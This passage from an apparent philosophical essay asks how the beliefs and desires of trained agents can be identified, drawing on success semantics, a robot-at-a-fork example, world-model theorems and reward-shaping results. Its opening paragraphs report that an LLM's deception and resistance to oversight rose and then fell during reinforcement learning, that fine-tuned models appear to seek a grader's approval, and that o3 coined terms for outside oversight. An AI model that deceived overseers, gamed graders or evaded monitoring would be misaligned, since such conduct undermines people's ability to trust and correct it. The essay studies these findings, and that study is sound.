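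All the evidence about growth over o3's training comes from a single run. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning and measured behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. The rate of such behaviour rose from 25.0% to 46.1%, then fell to 11.8% by the end. This measure differs from the one used for o3, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever rises early in training will keep rising.

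### What the implanted beliefs are about

The experiments with implanted beliefs provide the best evidence so far that a trained model can have something like a desire for reward. But we can interpret these experiments only if we know what the implanted beliefs mean. Højmark and colleagues know what their documents mean in English, and assume that the fine-tuned model has acquired a belief about the grader. They then infer from its actions whose approval it wants.

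Success semantics instead uses a model's desire to determine what its belief is about. The implanted state is about the grader's taste for comprehensions if using comprehensions satisfies the model's desire exactly when the grader has that taste. To apply this test, we must already know that the model wants the grader's approval. If it wanted users' approval instead, and used the word "grader" for users, it would write the same code after reading the same documents, but its belief would be about users.

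Asking the model what graders prefer doesn't rule this out, because we would have to interpret its answer. The models trained to please a known authority don't rule it out either, because the researchers used the same words to train them. A model that has read a great deal of English probably does use "grader" to mean graders, but we think so because of how it learned and uses the word, not because of its desire for reward.

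A model's use of a word can also change during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight from outside the scenario in its prompt. It also used "Redwood", the name of the research organisation, for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to spot such terms. They inferred what the terms referred to from the surrounding reasoning, without first establishing what the model wanted.

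## How much belief content changes with the choice of desire

The researchers who studied o3 could work out that "scoreboard" meant oversight without determining what the model wanted. Other contents seem to depend heavily on the desire. For example, L may be about a parcel, a tag or a scanner reading, depending on which of these the robot wants. We can compare the possibilities by writing a belief's content as a set of situations.

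Papineau mentions in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that some philosophers treat a belief's content as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which the belief is true. Success semantics lets us find this set once we have chosen a desire:

$$C_D(B) = \{\, w \in W : a(B,D) \text{ satisfies } D \text{ in } w \,\}$$

Here $W$ is the set of possible situations, and $a(B,D)$ is the action that the belief $B$ and the desire $D$ together cause. The content of $B$ relative to $D$ is the set of situations in $W$ in which that action would satisfy $D$. If two desires give the same set, $B$ has the same content whichever of them the agent has.

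### Eight situations at the fork

Suppose L is active and the robot turns left. There may or may not be a parcel on the left, there may or may not be a red tag there, and the scanner may be present or gone, which gives eight situations. For each situation, the table shows whether turning left would satisfy each of four desires: to get a logged reward, to reach a red tag, to reach a parcel, and the designer's desire for a parcel to be delivered.

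| Situation | Parcel | Tag | Scanner | Logged reward | Tag reached | Parcel reached | Designer's delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Present | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Present | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Present | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Removed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No | Removed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
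| 7 | No | Yes | Removed | No | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | Removed | No | No | No | No |

L's content relative to a desire is the list of situations with a "yes" in that desire's column. During training, the scanner was present and tags and parcels always came together, so only situations 1 and 4 could occur. Since the four columns agree in both, we can't tell from the training record which content L has.

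After engineers remove the scanner, the robot is in situation 5 or 8 as long as tags still come only on parcels. In situation 5, L is false if the robot wants a logged reward and true under the other three readings of its desire. The tag reading and the parcel reading differ in half of the eight situations, those with a loose tag or an untagged parcel.

The last two columns match only because the table leaves out anything that could go wrong after the robot reaches a parcel. Suppose the robot needs a lift to deliver parcels, and the lift sometimes breaks. L would then be true relative to the designer's desire only if there was a parcel on the left *and* the lift was working. The lift wouldn't matter relative to the desire to reach a parcel.

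The choice of desire changes a belief's content only if some possible situation would satisfy one desire but not another. In a building where every parcel has a tag and the lift never breaks, someone who wants to predict the robot's successes could use the tag, parcel and delivery readings interchangeably. The readings would still give the belief different contents, because situations could occur elsewhere that satisfy one desire but not another.

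### Why success semantics needs more than one desire

Whyte's first principle requires a true belief to guarantee the fulfilment of *any* desire it acts with. If no other beliefs are involved, the belief is true only in situations where all the actions it would cause succeed:

$$C(B) = \bigcap_{D} C_D(B)$$

Suppose a second robot has a state, M, that makes it turn left on days when it wants a parcel and on days when it wants a tag. Turning left would satisfy the desire for a parcel in situations 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the desire for a tag in situations 1, 3, 5 and 7. Only situations 1 and 5 satisfy both, so M means that there is a parcel *and* a tag on the left. Neither desire alone could give M such a specific content.

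This formula goes wrong when other beliefs help to cause the actions. The belief that the corner shop is a bakery would then also be about the opening hours and the friend's expertise. In such cases we have to keep only what the success conditions share, so each further desire helps to remove conditions that belong to other beliefs.

González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, doubts that comparing actions based on the same belief can remove every irrelevant condition for success from the belief's content. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. Using the water to cook pasta will fail if the pasta is rotten, but using it to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C doesn't depend on the pasta. Calibration will fail if the water is very salty, but salty water cooks pasta well, so comparing the two actions removes both conditions. However, very low air pressure or somebody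 knocking over the pot would spoil both actions. A third action might avoid these problems, but it would probably share some other obstacle with the first two.

Dokic and Engel argue that people don't have to think about every obstacle. Someone who lifts a glass is thereby in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table, and in this sense implicitly believes it. González de Prado Salas replies that this gives people the implicit belief only when they succeed. The problem arose from cases of failure, and someone who can't lift a glass because it is glued down has no such belief to explain the failure.

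The comparison also requires the agent to be disposed to do enough different things. An animal may use a representation for only a few purposes, and even a person in the eleventh century could have had beliefs about chairs without any idea of what to do with one in zero gravity. We could imagine extra actions for them, but the content would then depend on which ones we imagined. This lack of actions is a serious objection to the claim that success semantics gives every belief an exact content. It matters less if we only want to know whether a belief is about water or pasta, because a few actions can settle that.

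L is a much worse case than any of these. Relative to a logged reward, it is true in situations 1 and 3, but it would also be true if a scrap of red card or a loose wire made the scanner log +1. These cases have only one thing in common, which is that turning left brings a reward, so L means little more than "this turn will be rewarded". González de Prado Salas points out that success semantics is trivially right about beliefs like this, because their truth conditions are the success conditions of an action. Getting from a belief that drinking from a glass will succeed to a belief that the glass contains water is much harder and requires other desires, which the robot at the fork doesn't have.

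### Recovering a world model from an agent with many goals

A mathematical result shows how much we can learn when an agent does have many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that takes a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. They assume a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

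The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the loading bay and then returning to the fork, or choices between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance:

$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi P(\psi \mid \pi)$$

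If $\delta$ is 0.1, for instance, the agent must do at least 90% as well as the best policy for each goal.

Richens and colleagues prove that we can then estimate the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and seeing what it does. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate. The error is limited by

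$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose left turns reach the loading bay 80% of the time because a door sticks. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11 and about 0.06 for one that can handle depth 101. So an agent needs a more accurate model to succeed at longer tasks.

The method works by offering the agent a choice. We could ask the robot to do one of two things:

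- ring a bell, then make ten left turns at the fork, of which *at most* $r$ reach the bay;
- flash a light, then make ten left turns at the fork, of which *more than* $r$ reach the bay.

The robot can't control how often the door sticks, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. If $r$ is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so a perfectly competent robot flashes its light. If $r$ is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 0.62, so it rings the bell. Without looking inside the robot or watching the door, we can infer from this switch that the probability of reaching the bay is between about 0.74 and 0.84.

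Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve goals that their next step can fulfil, are an exception. Such an agent can act optimally if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely, so we may learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices. This fits what we found for L, which leads to a single turn for the sake of a single outcome.

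### What the theorem says about content

The theorem of Richens and colleagues derives a model from behaviour and a goal, just as success semantics derives beliefs from actions and desires. Planning instead derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a model.

It also suggests a way to find out what an agent's desire is for without first knowing its beliefs. If the robot treated a request for parcels as a request for pillows, it would do badly at fetching parcels and fail the competence condition. If an agent reliably achieves thousands of different goals, its successes are good evidence of what each goal input means to it.

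However, the condition compares the agent with the best policy in the *real* environment, so the model we recover has to be nearly true. A robot with a badly mistaken map would fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply, even though it might have many beliefs. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes, but we have to assume from the start that the agent has a model.

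Having a world model in this sense isn't the same as having beliefs either. The term "world model" is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists meanings that range from predictors of an environment's dynamics to video generators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of transition probabilities that we can calculate from the policy. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming the agent uses this model to plan, or that it *knows* what the model contains. Success semantics requires a state that combines with a desire to cause an action, and the theorem doesn't identify such a state.

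*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows how much the result depends on what the goals are about. It extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully see their environment, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The theorem holds even if every place looks identical to the agent, which may achieve a goal without realising it.

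An agent that can't see where it is can still have goals about real places. To choose well between two such goals, it must act as if it knew the real probabilities. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are only about what the agent observes, it can act optimally without knowing the underlying world. Similarly, a robot whose goals were all about scanner readings could be perfectly competent without its behaviour revealing anything about parcels. Having many goals helps to determine belief content, but only if the goals are about the things we want the beliefs to be about.

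Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for all its goals without encoding which of two simultaneous features causes the other. So even if the robot has goals about both parcels and tags, we might not be able to tell from its behaviour whether it represents the tags as being there because of the parcels.

### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Richens and colleagues know the agent's goal and try to infer its model. Inferring the goal from behaviour is harder, even if we know exactly how the building works. One reason is *reward shaping*, in which designers add rewards to help a system learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of added reward never changes which policy is best.

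To use it, we give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, we add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. Suppose the left-hand corridor leads to the loading bay, which brings a reward of 1, and the right-hand corridor leads to an empty room, which brings 0. We set $\gamma$ to 0.9 and give the right-hand corridor a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. Entering that corridor now brings an extra $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and leaving it for the room brings an extra −5.

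| Route | Original rewards | Discounted total | Shaped rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor, then loading bay | 0, then 1 | 0.9 | 0, then 1 | 0.9 |
| Right corridor, then empty room | 0, then 0 | 0 | 4.5, then −5 | 0 |

The second reward on each route counts for 0.9 of its value, so the penalty cancels the bonus. If the places where the routes end have a potential of 0, the extra rewards always cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every route, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also show that, without knowing more about the environment, we can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. For example, if we gave the robot the bonus of 4.5 without the later penalty, it would do better to turn right.

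The best policy still avoids the right-hand corridor under the shaped rewards, though someone who saw only those rewards might think the robot was meant to like it. This mistake needn't affect what we say about L, because if the robot wants the highest total reward, L is true whenever turning left brings at least as much total reward as turning right, and this happens in the same situations under both rewards. The choice between the rewards would matter more for a state that predicted the *next* reward. On entering the right-hand corridor, a prediction of 0 would be correct under the original reward and wrong under the shaped one.

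Watching the robot learn may not help us identify the reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the same potentials included in its initial value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. If we treat reward as the object of desire and value estimates as beliefs, one robot has an additional desire and the other starts with different beliefs, even though they behave the same way.

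### Any goal can fit any behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that observing an agent in several tasks can reduce this kind of ambiguity. But we normally have to assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without this assumption.

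They imagine an observer who knows everything a person would do in every state, but not why. The person has a reward function $R$, which represents their preferences, and a *planner* $p$, which turns preferences into behaviour. The planner covers all the person's reasoning, including their biases. The observer has to find a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the person's policy. Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway.

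The same applies to machines. The table gives five explanations of a robot that always goes to parcels.

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach parcels | It picks the best action |
| To avoid parcels | It picks the worst action |
| To do exactly what it does | It picks the action with the most immediate reward |
| Not to do what it does | It picks the action with the least immediate reward |
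| Nothing | It does the same things whatever its goal |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Every correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the last three contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. The second is about as simple as the first, since reversing both the goal and the method takes very little extra code.

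Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for people, the sensible explanation is probably *more* complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and all these comparisons depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the result for behaviour alone doesn't depend on simplicity, and it means we need some further assumption to infer what anyone wants.

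### What could narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann call these further assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and we can't get them from observation alone. They think people must share some of them, since we often agree about when somebody has made a mistake.

Success semantics already includes one. Under Whyte's second principle, a desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. So a robot that had true beliefs and always picked the worst way to avoid parcels would not count as wanting to avoid them. This rules out the second and fourth explanations in the table. The third fails because a desire to do whatever one does can never go unsatisfied, and the fifth fails because it gives the robot no desire we could use to work out its beliefs.

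But we can still interpret the robot as wanting to avoid parcels if we change the beliefs we attribute to it instead of the planner. It might want to avoid parcels and always believe that they are in the other corridor, much as Ramsey's chicken might want to go hungry and believe that the caterpillars are nourishing. To rule out this interpretation, we need a constraint on beliefs as well.

One option is to require that beliefs usually respond correctly to the evidence. If a state becomes active when the camera shows a parcel on the left, it would be odd to read it as a belief that the parcel is on the right. This requirement is a good reason to reject the reversed reading, but it doesn't settle whether L is about parcels, tags or red things in general, because a state can respond to things it isn't about.

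We can also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners are defined only by the policies they produce, but two robots can behave identically and work differently. We could tell Wiewiora's learners apart, for example, by checking which one receives the extra rewards. If a robot stores its map separately from its rewards, as R-max does, we can change one, keep the other fixed, and see how the robot behaves. This is the most promising constraint for machines, since engineers can run such tests far more easily than psychologists can. It helps less with networks like the CoinRun agent's, where nobody has found separate parts that we could call its map and its goal.

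Requiring a state to keep the same content across many actions and desires rules out more readings. Interpretationists also use this requirement to try to choose between readings. The false-belief reading of the parcel-avoiding robot becomes hard to maintain if the robot can also weigh parcels, stack them and steer round them on request. This test cannot be applied to L, because L only ever makes the robot turn left.

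Finally, González de Prado Salas discusses Simon Blackburn's proposal that a representation refers to whatever helps to explain why actions based on it typically succeed, when they do. González de Prado Salas objects that what counts as an explanation depends on our interests. We might explain a bird's catching an insect by the insect's path or by the state of the air, but the bird presumably doesn't represent the air. The robot raises a further difficulty, because the tag explains why a left turn earned a reward, while the parcel explains why it led to a delivery. We would have to decide which of these counts as success before we could use Blackburn's proposal to determine what L refers to.
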